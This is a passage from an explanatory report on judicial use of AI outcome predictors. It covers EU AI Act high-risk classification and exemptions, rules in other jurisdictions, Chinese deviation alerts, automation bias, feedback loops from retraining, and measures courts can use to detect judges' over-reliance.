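The European Union's AI Act puts most duties on a tool's provider, meaning the company or body that develops the tool or has it developed, and some on the court that uses it. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case. Courts may use high-risk tools, but the tools must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. The entry on judicial authorities wouldn't apply if the homeowner's lawyer used the same predictor, because lawyers don't act on the court's behalf.

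Article 6(3) contains exemptions, and two of them could cover a post-decision check. One is for tools that improve the result of a human activity that is already complete. The other is for tools that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. (Two further exemptions, for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, cover work such as sorting incoming claims.)

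The European Commission published its reading of these exemptions for consultation on 19 May 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes an example very close to the roof case. After the judge has drafted a decision, a tool compares the draft with the case file and lists factual questions that the draft doesn't seem to address. The Commission would exempt this as an improvement to completed work, as long as the tool doesn't assess credibility, determine what happened or suggest an answer. The tool could therefore point out that the draft never mentions the dehumidifier invoice of 10 May, but not conclude that the homeowner must have known about the leak by then. Tools that flag contradictions in finished work can also be exempt.

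On the Commission's reading, the exemption for tools that improve a decision does not cover one that tells the judge who should win. The Commission says an improvement must not change anyone's rights or legal position, and a system that checks a decision and offers a substantially different one does more than improve it. A tool that analyses the facts, picks out relevant precedents and suggests how they apply is not exempt either. The protocol described earlier requires much of this, because it shows the judge legal points and the cases supporting them, so a court that adopted it should expect its tool to count as high-risk.

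### Does a prediction only detect a departure?

The exemption for detecting departures looks more promising for an outcome predictor. The European Commission accepts that a tool may compare a person's assessment with earlier decisions, and that the comparison may lead a human reviewer to replace the assessment. It attaches these conditions:

- The person must have completed every step of the assessment before the comparison.
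- The tool must not infer criteria from earlier decisions and propose a new assessment based on them.
- The human review must be meaningful and comprehensive, so the tool has to give information about the discrepancy as well as flag it.

A full draft that the judge is ready to sign should meet the first condition, but a provisional result with a few notes might not, because the judge would still have work to do.

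The main obstacle is the ban on proposing a new assessment, because a predictor does roughly that. The provider could hide the forecast and display only a message that the draft departs from the usual pattern. This would help with prison terms, because the message needn't reveal what term the tool expected. But in the roof case either the homeowner or the builder wins, so a judge who has drafted a judgment for the homeowner and reads that it is unusual knows that the tool predicted a win for the builder.

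Explaining the discrepancy brings the tool even closer to proposing a decision, because it gives the judge a competing result and a reason for it. But the explanation also gives the judge something specific to check. If the tool reports that similar claims failed because of late notice, the judge can look into that issue, which is far more useful than a flag alone.

The Commission's own, more cautious example of this exemption is a tool that analyses officials' past eligibility decisions for quality assurance, without proposing outcomes in live cases. A predictor that a judge consults before signing a decision probably doesn't qualify. Copus's proposal fits the exemption better because its tool picks out decisions that a panel has already made, and other judges then review them.

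The draft guidelines call for a narrow reading of every exemption because an exempt tool should not materially influence the outcome, yet they allow a comparison to prompt a review that changes the outcome. The Commission may resolve this tension in the final version, but the EU's Court of Justice has ultimate authority to interpret the Act.

### Profiling the parties or the judge

A tool in one of the Annex III categories loses any exemption if it profiles people, as a tool that scores a defendant's risk does. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or behaviour, such as by predicting how reliable they are.

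A predictor for building claims might avoid profiling if it used only the contract, the dates and the expert's report. The European Commission takes a similar view of a customs tool, because the tool assesses the risk that goods break the rules and doesn't evaluate a person. If the predictor used the homeowner's past lawsuits to estimate her honesty, it would be profiling her.

In another of the Commission's examples, a recruitment tool looks for departures from earlier hiring decisions but loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts a particular judge's decisions from his past rulings would probably profile him. Zambrano found such models the most accurate in French custody cases, so the most accurate models may also be the least likely to be exempt from the high-risk rules.

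### What high-risk status changes, and when

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to disregard the output and must stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission considers a tool high-risk even if the judge is free to ignore its predictions, because human oversight is a requirement for tools already in that category.

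An exempt tool is not subject to the high-risk duties, including Article 14. The exemption therefore rests on the assumption that a check on finished work carries little risk of automation bias. In the Spanish experiments on criminal verdicts, however, people who had already recorded their own answer still did badly once they saw a wrong rating.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their assessment before selling the tool and register the tool in an EU database. National authorities can reclassify the tool and penalize a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The homeowner may learn from the database that a tool exists, but not whether her judge used it.

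The high-risk rules may not cover the least controlled version of the check, in which a judge consults a general chatbot, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intended, not on how a judge uses the tool. If a company sells a chatbot for office work and a judge asks it who should win, that doesn't in itself make the chatbot high-risk. However, a court that adopted it for this purpose might take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

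None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The main reasons were that the technical standards were late and national authorities weren't in place. Only one of the standards had come out by 21 October 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated that day.

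The amending regulation simplified registration but left the exemptions in Article 6(3) unchanged. Tools on the market before the new date get a further grace period unless their design changes significantly. For at least another year, then, a court in the EU can give its judges a predictor without meeting the high-risk requirements, although fair-trial and data-protection law already apply.

### The Council of Europe, France and China

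The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, published an ethical charter for courts in 2018 through its commission on the efficiency of justice. Under the charter's principle of user control, a judge must be able to review the data behind a result and need not follow that result, given the particular features of the case. The charter lists predicting court decisions and profiling judges among the applications that need more scientific study before ordinary use.

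France has a stricter rule, which since 2019 has made it an offence to reuse judges' identity data to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The ban protects judges from being ranked on their records, but it also makes it harder for them to learn that their decisions differ from their colleagues'. A tool trained on a whole court's decisions without the judges' names should fall outside the ban.

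China's Supreme People's Court is more permissive in a December 2022 opinion. AI may not decide cases in a judge's place, and its output may serve only as a reference. Users may decline its help or stop using it at any time. As written, these rules allow every form of check in the roof case. But the opinion also allows AI output as a reference in the supervision of judges, and a judge may feel less free to ignore a prediction if a supervisor can see it too.

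### The United States and Canada

The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. It doesn't settle whether a judge may ask AI to criticize a finished draft, because that isn't clearly delegation.

State rules vary. California told its courts to adopt an AI policy by December 2025 or ban the technology, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Law360 has California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* (2025). The rules allow judges to use AI "for adjudicative tasks" but leave questions of judicial ethics to the state Supreme Court.

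Those ethics questions may matter more than the AI policies. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct generally bars judges from considering communications made outside the presence of the parties or their lawyers, and from investigating the facts independently. The National Center for State Courts warns in *AI & the courts* that AI output could arguably count as information from outside the case.

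On that view, the 80% figure would be harder to justify than a search for contradictions, which need not add any new information about the dispute. Under the model code, a judge may take written advice on the law from a disinterested expert if he notifies the parties in advance and lets them respond to the advice. Courts could use the same procedure for predictions, which would let the homeowner respond to the figure.

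Judges and scholars have also written unofficial advice. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025) starts from the principle that judicial authority belongs only to judicial officers. Few people dispute this principle, but it leaves open what a judge may ask after writing a draft. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026) reports that four judges and a law professor published a longer guide, based on the model code, in August 2026.

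The Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* page warns of anchoring bias, automation bias, and confirmation bias, in which people accept an AI result because it fits what they already think. Most official rules overlook confirmation bias. A judge who has just finished a draft is especially exposed to it, because he may stop looking for mistakes if the tool agrees with him.

The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines allow AI to assist judges but never to override them, according to Law360's *AI in the courtroom*. Under the guidelines, judges should also understand how a system reaches its conclusions, so that they can explain their own decisions. This favours a tool that points to a clause in the contract over one that gives an unexplained percentage, though it doesn't forbid either.

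### Who allows which check

The table applies these rules to a judge who has finished a draft but not signed it. "Leaves open" means the rule doesn't mention the check or is too vague to settle whether it is allowed. Several entries depend on general wording that a court or disciplinary body might read differently, and the EU entries follow the Commission's draft.

| Rules | Look for contradictions or gaps | Ask a language model who should win | Compare the draft with an outcome prediction |
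|---|---|---|---|
| Australian judges' guide | Leaves open, but probably a "supportive use" | Probably forbids | Leaves open if the predictor is not generative AI |
| Administrative Review Tribunal, non-judicial members | Forbids with generative AI | Forbids | Forbids with generative AI, otherwise leaves open |
| England and Wales | Permits on a secure system | Discourages | Leaves open, but the judge must verify anything he relies on |
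| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Permits, usually without high-risk duties | Permits, with high-risk duties if the tool is intended for this use | Permits, probably with high-risk duties |
| France, in addition to EU rules | No further rule in the 2019 law | No further rule in the 2019 law | Forbids predictors that profile identified judges |
| Council of Europe guidance | Leaves open | Leaves open, but the judge must stay in control | Wants more study first |
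| China | Permits for reference | Permits for reference | Permits for reference |
| US federal guidance and model conduct code | Leaves open | Leaves open, but the judge must decide | Leaves open, but the figure may count as outside information |
| Canadian guidelines | Leaves open | Leaves open, but AI must not override the judge | Leaves open, but favours tools that judges can explain |

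## How an optional check can become the default decision

Nearly all the rules that allow judges to use a prediction also let them ignore it. Whether a judge does so depends partly on factors that no AI policy covers, such as how many cases he has to finish that month and who will ask him to explain his decision. The judge in the roof case might do the check properly in his first year with the tool and sign whatever it predicts by his fifth, even if no rule changes.

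### A thousand recommendations

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the senior civil judge in England and Wales, uses language models every day and thinks judges have no choice but to adopt them. But in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture he gave in Sydney on 18 August, Vos (2026) predicts that if a judge has 1,000 decisions in front of him, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval" of the machine's recommendations.

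Reviewing 1,000 recommendations would take about six months of full-time work at an hour each, or about two weeks at five minutes each. A court that bought the tool to clear a backlog is unlikely to plan for six months of review.

Vos says he finds it hardest to decide where to draw the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions. He thinks commercial research software probably raises no rule-of-law problem, but the same software can also recommend who should win, and it does so far faster than a judge can check the recommendation. A judge who agrees with the software after studying the file for a day signs the same document as one who agrees after skimming it for five minutes. Apart from the time each judge spent and any notes he made, there is little evidence of how he reviewed the case. Vos would allow machine-made decisions if the parties freely consent to them. If a judge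 gradually moves from using the software for help to approving its output, the parties get a machine-made decision without being asked for their consent.

His argument is a prediction without data, but caseloads can rise quickly once a court has such tools. Zheng (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, with the help of an AI system that the city's intermediate court built in 2024. If a judge works 2,000 hours a year, the time per case fell from about four hours to 2.7. The system may have saved time on typing and searching rather than on thinking. But judges spent the saved time on more cases, and a judge with 744 cases has less time to reread a file when a prediction surprises him.

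An optional check does not inevitably become the default decision. Utah's bail judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and departed from about half of the recommendations they saw. But departing took almost no effort, because they only had to enter a different choice on a screen. When a tool also drafts the judgment, a judge who disagrees has to write his own, so agreeing can save him hours.

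A judge who writes his judgment before seeing the prediction doesn't save time by adopting it, because changing the result means more work. A heavy workload is more likely to make him skip the real draft and type "homeowner wins" so that the software will show him the prediction. The software could require reasons first, but he could enter thin ones. A better protection is for the court to run only as many checks as its judges have time to do properly. If they can carefully reread only 200 of 1,000 files, the court should check only 200 cases.

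### The cost of explaining a departure

In 2018, a Dutch judge expected that colleagues would soon have to explain their departures from predictions. Having to do so would burden even a judge with plenty of time. Prakken replies that the demand makes no sense, because a tool's accuracy doesn't make its prediction the normal decision in a particular case. But a duty to explain could change the behaviour even of a judge who fully agreed with Prakken.

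Suppose the judge thinks the homeowner has a slightly better case, but the prediction favors the other side. If both rulings took the same work, he would rule for her. But if ruling for her meant writing a memo to the head of his court and having a departure from the prediction on his record, he might decide that his slight preference wasn't worth it. Following the prediction requires no memo, and nobody will ask him why he agreed with it.

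Fear of blame adds to the pressure to follow a prediction. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026), a study of an AI system for criminal cases in Shanghai, found that the system's complexity gave officials an excuse when a sentence turned out to be wrong, because the fault might lie with the algorithm, its developer, the prosecutor or the judge. A judge who departs from a prediction and makes a mistake has nobody to share the blame with.

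Requiring judges to explain in writing why they departed from a tool's recommendation might expose biases they hadn't noticed. This could matter in a place like Virginia, where judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black offenders. But the requirement also makes departing more work than agreeing. A court could even this out by also asking for a short explanation in a random sample of the cases in which the judge agreed with the tool.

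### Chinese deviation alerts

Chinese courts have gone furthest in attaching consequences when a judge departs from the norm. The Diplomat (2019) described an early "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts were developing, mainly for criminal sentences. If a judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases, the software automatically warned the judge's superiors, who could then start a review.

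In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) draws on fieldwork and official documents to describe a check that now begins before the judge has finished. Judges must first search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects. If a draft diverges from earlier rulings or internal guidelines, an alert appears, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must justify the deviation to the court's leadership before proceeding. One provincial high court described the change as a move from people watching people to algorithms watching people. Luo also reports that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it, rather than checking the recommendation after reaching their own decision.

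A Chinese study of AI-assisted judging, *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, used 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges, to build models that predict sentences. It then compared the predictions with the sentences judges had imposed. If the model predicts 18 months and the judge gives 30, the deviation is 12 months. To compare charges, the study divided the median deviation for each charge by its median sentence. The ratio was highest for producing or selling obscene material, harbouring offenders and misappropriating funds.

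The study concludes that these charges are the most likely to produce deviant sentences, but a high ratio could equally mean that the model predicts them badly. Legal experts examined only two of the flagged cases. The model's input also included the part of each judgment that gives the court's own view of the case, which is a form of leakage. If a live alert worked the same way, a judge could presumably avoid it by describing the offence in terms that fit the sentence he wanted.

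Who sees the alerts matters more than how they are calculated. In *被敞视的法官* (roughly, "The Judge Under Constant View"), Fan (2024) explains that alerts help court presidents and division heads supervise judges. A court in Taizhou uses 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue warnings. The software issues no warning while a judge stays within its limits, but the judge knows that superiors can look at his work at any stage. Appraisals affect his rank, his bonus and whether he keeps his post. Fan argues that a judge who follows his own interests will therefore use less of his discretion and aim to satisfy the formal standards. Fan bases this argument on official documents and theory, and did not measure how judges behave.

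Other officials may also be monitoring judges' decisions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* reports that each court in Yibin chooses in advance which kinds of case the system should flag. The system then warns a higher-ranked court, where a person decides what to do. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* (2025) reports that from December 2022 to June 2023, nine prosecutors' offices tested software that searched criminal judgments for possible errors prosecutors could challenge.

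The Supreme People's Court says that users may decline AI help at any time, but this freedom means little to judges who must justify themselves to their superiors. Earlier scholars worried that judges would lose the incentive to disagree with the software. In *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, Papagianneas and Junius (2023) reply that this may be the purpose of the reforms. A court elsewhere that used the same software without a supervisor would have a different system, but it could add a supervisor later with very little technical work.

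In *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, a Chinese article on AI and sentencing law, Wang Yijue (2025) argues that courts should not attach many conditions to departures from predicted sentences, because predictions already pull judges towards the average of past sentences. Wang also points out that the alerts compare only the final sentences, so they can't show whether a judge departed because the offender was more to blame than usual or because he seemed likely to offend again. If an alert separated the two, the judge would at least know which part of his reasoning to check.

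### Whether the alerts have changed sentences

There is little evidence on whether these alerts have changed sentences. Luo gives no figures. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) analyses official reports on two supervision platforms, including Yibin's, but does not study how judges use them.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Xu (2025), in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, examined more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and found that the compulsory search for similar cases had substantially widened the influence of past decisions. *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (2024) compared 523 judgments and found that courts reasoned more alike in more similar cases but did not impose significantly closer sentences. One would expect closer sentences if alerts had forced judges to sentence alike, but the study did not test the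 effect of alerts, and it measured similarity by comparing the wording of judgments.

Judges may also need less correction than the alerts imply. *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, a study of almost 50,000 Beijing judgments for five common types of crime, found that the identity of the judge explained only 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, while a few departed from it significantly, some of them for several types of crime. The study proposes concentrating on those few. This seems more sensible than an alert for every unusual draft, because an unusual offence could explain one unusual sentence more easily than a pattern across many cases.

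Wu and Lin provide the only direct figures on what judges accept. In Shanghai, prosecutors use the 206 system to find similar cases and recommend sentences. Judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations prosecutors made with the system and 65.6% of those made without it. This difference doesn't show that the system swayed judges, because prosecutors may have used it in simpler cases, or it may have brought their recommendations closer to the sentences judges would have imposed without it.

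In the Shanghai system, a prediction can reach a judge through the prosecutor. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the system's number first had great difficulty departing from it. In 87% of Chinese criminal cases, the defendant pleads guilty under a leniency scheme. Lin and Li explain in *Bindingness or Determinacy* that, by law, courts should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommendation in those cases. A judge who never opens the software may therefore receive its number as a prosecutor's recommendation, with a legal presumption in its favour. Wu and Lin suggest requiring judges to form an initial view before they consult AI. In cases like these, judges would also have to form that view before they read the prosecutor's recommendation.

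### How giving way makes a tool look more accurate

A tool can also gain authority from decisions it has influenced. Suppose judges working without it would agree with its predictions in a share *a* of cases, and judges using it defer to it in a share *d* of the rest. The measured agreement is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*d*.

Suppose judges would agree with the tool unaided in 80% of cases (*a*) and defer to it in 50% of the rest (*d*). Out of 1,000 cases, they would agree unaided in 800 and defer in another 100, so 900 decisions would match the tool's predictions. The tool's measured accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%, although its predictions had not changed.

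| Share of disagreements in which judges give way | Measured agreement | Disagreements left per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 200 |
| 25% | 85% | 150 |
| 50% | 90% | 100 |
| 75% | 95% | 50 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Raji and Liu use the same distinction in their model of judges. They define responsiveness as the probability that a judge follows a recommendation when she would otherwise have decided differently, and point out that the agreement rate will be higher than this. The randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment allow a rough estimate of *d*, because they recorded agreement with and without the tool. It was about 19% in Wisconsin and 10% in Utah. (These are net figures, since some judges may have moved away from a recommendation after seeing it.)

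Without such a comparison, a court can't tell whether judges are following the tool or would have made the same decisions anyway. Manchanda and colleagues found that short formulas captured many Texas magistrates' bail decisions, though the magistrates never saw the formulas. An agreement rate of 90% could therefore mean that judges would have agreed with the tool in 90% of cases without seeing it, and that it has no influence. It could also mean that they would have agreed in 50% of cases and give way in four out of five disagreements.

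If the court mistakes the rise from 80% to 90% for an improvement in the predictor and announces it, judges have a new reason to defer to it, and *d* may rise again. Bex and Prakken describe a possible outcome in which every judge follows the predictor, so its accuracy reaches 100%, and people start to treat the predicted decision as the legally correct one even if nobody can justify it.

### How retraining can freeze the law

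Developers retrain a prediction tool on recent decisions to keep it up to date. If judges deferred to the tool in some of those decisions, the new version learns partly from the old version's output. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of how predictions change what they predict, calls this a model feedback loop and warns that the effects of such loops may become visible only after people have used the model for some time.

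Suppose courts have always rejected claims by homeowners who reported a leak late to a builder who already knew about it, so the tool predicts that these claims will fail. Judges then begin to think the rule is unfair, and 60% of them would now allow such a claim. Without the tool, about 60% of these claims would succeed, and a retrained model would start to predict success. But if the judges who favour the homeowner follow the tool's prediction instead half the time, only 30% succeed. The retrained model still predicts failure, and the view most judges hold appears to be a minority view.

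More generally, if a share *s* of judges would allow the claim on their own, but they give way to the prediction in a share *d* of cases, the share of claims that succeed is *s*(1 − *d*). The prediction changes only when this share passes one half, which requires *s* to exceed 0.5/(1 − *d*). If judges gave way as rarely as in Utah, about 56% of them would have to favour allowing the claim before the prediction changed. At the Wisconsin rate, a little over 60% would. If they gave way half the time, the prediction would never change, even if every judge would have allowed the claim without it.

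Real courts can escape this. Judges who feel strongly may give way to the prediction less often, and an appeal court can settle the point in a single ruling. It would also help if the tool showed that 30% of these claims now succeed, up from none, instead of only predicting "fails", because judges could then see that opinion was changing. New legislation can settle the point too, but at first there are no decisions under the new law for the tool to learn from. Papagianneas and Junius mention scholars who find it unclear how Chinese systems would incorporate such changes.

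A type of claim can also disappear from the data. If the homeowners' lawyers see the prediction and advise against suing, no judge can reconsider the rule. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a similar loop, in which decisions shrink a group's share of the training data and, in extreme cases, remove the group entirely.

Accuracy figures would not show any of this. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) observes that when a model is repeatedly retrained as people respond to its predictions, success amounts to making the population highly predictable. Lawyers value predictability, but a court that always rejected late claims would be perfectly predictable even if the rule were unfair.

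Retraining can also make a temporary policy last. After the 2011 disorder in England, courts passed heavier sentences to deter others, and the appeal court approved. Wang warns that an algorithm trained on those sentences, without any theory of punishment built into it, would give a distorted estimate of a proportionate sentence. A judge who followed it in an ordinary year would unknowingly be applying an emergency policy.

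A post-decision check makes much of this easier to control because the locked drafts record what judges decided before they saw the prediction. A court can retrain and test the tool on those drafts instead of the final judgments, and compare the two to measure *a* and *d* directly. The drafts won't be completely independent of the tool, since a judge who has used it for years can often guess its prediction. So the court should also withhold the tool from a random share of cases and use them as a baseline.

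### Skills that judges stop using

Kyrou reports that Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia, warned in March 2026 that relying too heavily on technology could gradually de-skill people in resolving disputes. According to The Decoder, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan accepts that AI might make her country's courts somewhat more efficient and fair, but she fears that judges will draw less on their own experience and training and that people will become dependent on technology.

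Judges learn to spot missed deadlines by looking for them, sometimes overlooking one, and being corrected on appeal. If a tool reliably catches missed deadlines, a judge has less reason to look and gets less practice. Running the check after he has decided preserves his practice in weighing evidence and writing reasons, but he may stop reviewing his own draft critically once he knows that software will check it next. A judge appointed after the tool arrived might never learn to review his drafts this way. This would matter most when the tool was wrong, because he would need that skill to notice the error.

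The experiments with radiologists, pathologists and other doctors described earlier don't test French and Zhang's predictions, because they measured how people worked with a tool over a short period, not what they could still do unaided after years of using one. The effect could also go the other way. Law students who practised with the CATO program got better at arguing from precedents, so a tool that explains which legal point a judge missed might teach him to find such points himself.

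A court could test this by giving its judges a few old files each year, without the tool, and counting how many known mistakes they find. To learn whether heavy use weakens the skill, it could randomly assign some judges to use the tool in every case and others to use it in half their cases, then compare the two groups. New judges could develop the skill by working without the tool for their first year or two.

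### A public that accepts a signature

Judges might keep checking carefully if the public insisted on it, but experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the public won't. In those experiments, even a minimal human review closed the fairness gap, though only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

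People who rate a hypothetical decision have no stake in it, but a homeowner who has lost her claim has good reason to ask how carefully the judge considered it. She can complain that the judge reviewed a prediction too hastily only if she knows there was one. Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the 206 system and often don't know that officials are using it.

Publishing how long judges spend on each review might not help much, since participants took little notice of how thorough the review was. Pressure would have to come from people who can examine the process, such as appeal judges with access to the sealed records, or an auditor. The parties' lawyers could add to that pressure if the court told them how often judges change their drafts after seeing the tool's predictions.

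### Why influence sometimes fades

Judges will not necessarily come to depend on a tool. Virginia's judges followed their sentencing tool less over time, and the judges Esthappan interviewed described using scores for their own purposes rather than simply following them. Some of the pressures may also work against each other. A judge with too many cases may approve whatever the tool recommends, or he may stop opening it, especially if it interrupts him often.

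The evidence from Virginia is less reassuring about outcome predictors, because their mistakes are harder for judges to see. If a judge follows a low risk score, gives an offender probation and sees him back in court a month later, the judge has reason to doubt the tool. But when a judge gives way to an outcome predictor, his own decision makes the prediction come true. He will find out that it was a mistake only if the losing party appeals and wins. Judges may lose trust in a bad outcome predictor more slowly than in a bad risk score.

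### Warning signs that a court can measure

No single figure shows that judges have become dependent on a tool, because each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| What the court measures | Worrying pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that judges change to match the prediction | The share rises, and fewer changes cite a new point from the file | The tool has become better at finding real mistakes |
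| Drafts that disagree with the prediction | The share falls, but not in cases kept away from the tool | The cases kept away were harder by chance |
| Time from opening the file to locking the draft | It falls sharply, and the reasons get shorter | Other software has saved typing and searching |
| Time spent after a disagreement | It is no longer than after an agreement | The judge had already considered the point |
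| Planted wrong predictions | Judges accept more of them each year | The test files have become harder |

Departure rates are the easiest measure to collect but also the easiest to misread. If judges depart from 10% of predictions, they may be deferring to the tool, or it may simply predict their decisions well. Cases that judges decide without seeing a prediction help to separate these explanations. The tool can still process those cases without showing anyone the result. If the judges' decisions differ from its predictions in 20% of them, judges who do see predictions are probably deferring in about half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

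The time a judge spends on the file is most informative when the court compares different kinds of case. A judge who spends four minutes on the file after seeing the tool's prediction, whether or not it matches his own view, is probably not rereading anything. The court shouldn't turn time spent into a target, however, because a judge could meet it by leaving the file open without reading it.

Planting wrong predictions is the most direct test, since it shows what judges do when the tool fails. The court should use closed cases with a clear answer, such as those decided by a missed deadline. It should never use live cases, because a homeowner might lose as a result of the test. The wrong predictions should come from the tool's past mistakes so they are plausible. Judges should know that the court runs such tests, but not which predictions are wrong.

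Suppose 30 judges each read ten files. Of these 300 readings, a third come with a correct prediction, a third with a wrong one and a third with none. The judges make mistakes in 10% of the readings without a prediction, 6% of those with a correct prediction and 25% of those with a wrong one. If the tool is right in 80% of real cases, the judges' overall error rate with it would be about 9.8%, almost the same as without it. If they accept more wrong predictions the next year, and their error rate on those files rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 12.8%. The tool would now be making their decisions worse, even though its accuracy had not changed. With only 100 readings in each group, chance could account for a difference of several points, so a court would need to repeat the test before relying on small changes.

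The court also has to decide who sees the results. If the results go to the people who control promotions, a judge has a reason to reject a few predictions just to look independent, and the homeowner's case might be one of them. An auditor with no say over judges' careers could publish the figures for the whole court and privately give each judge his own figures.
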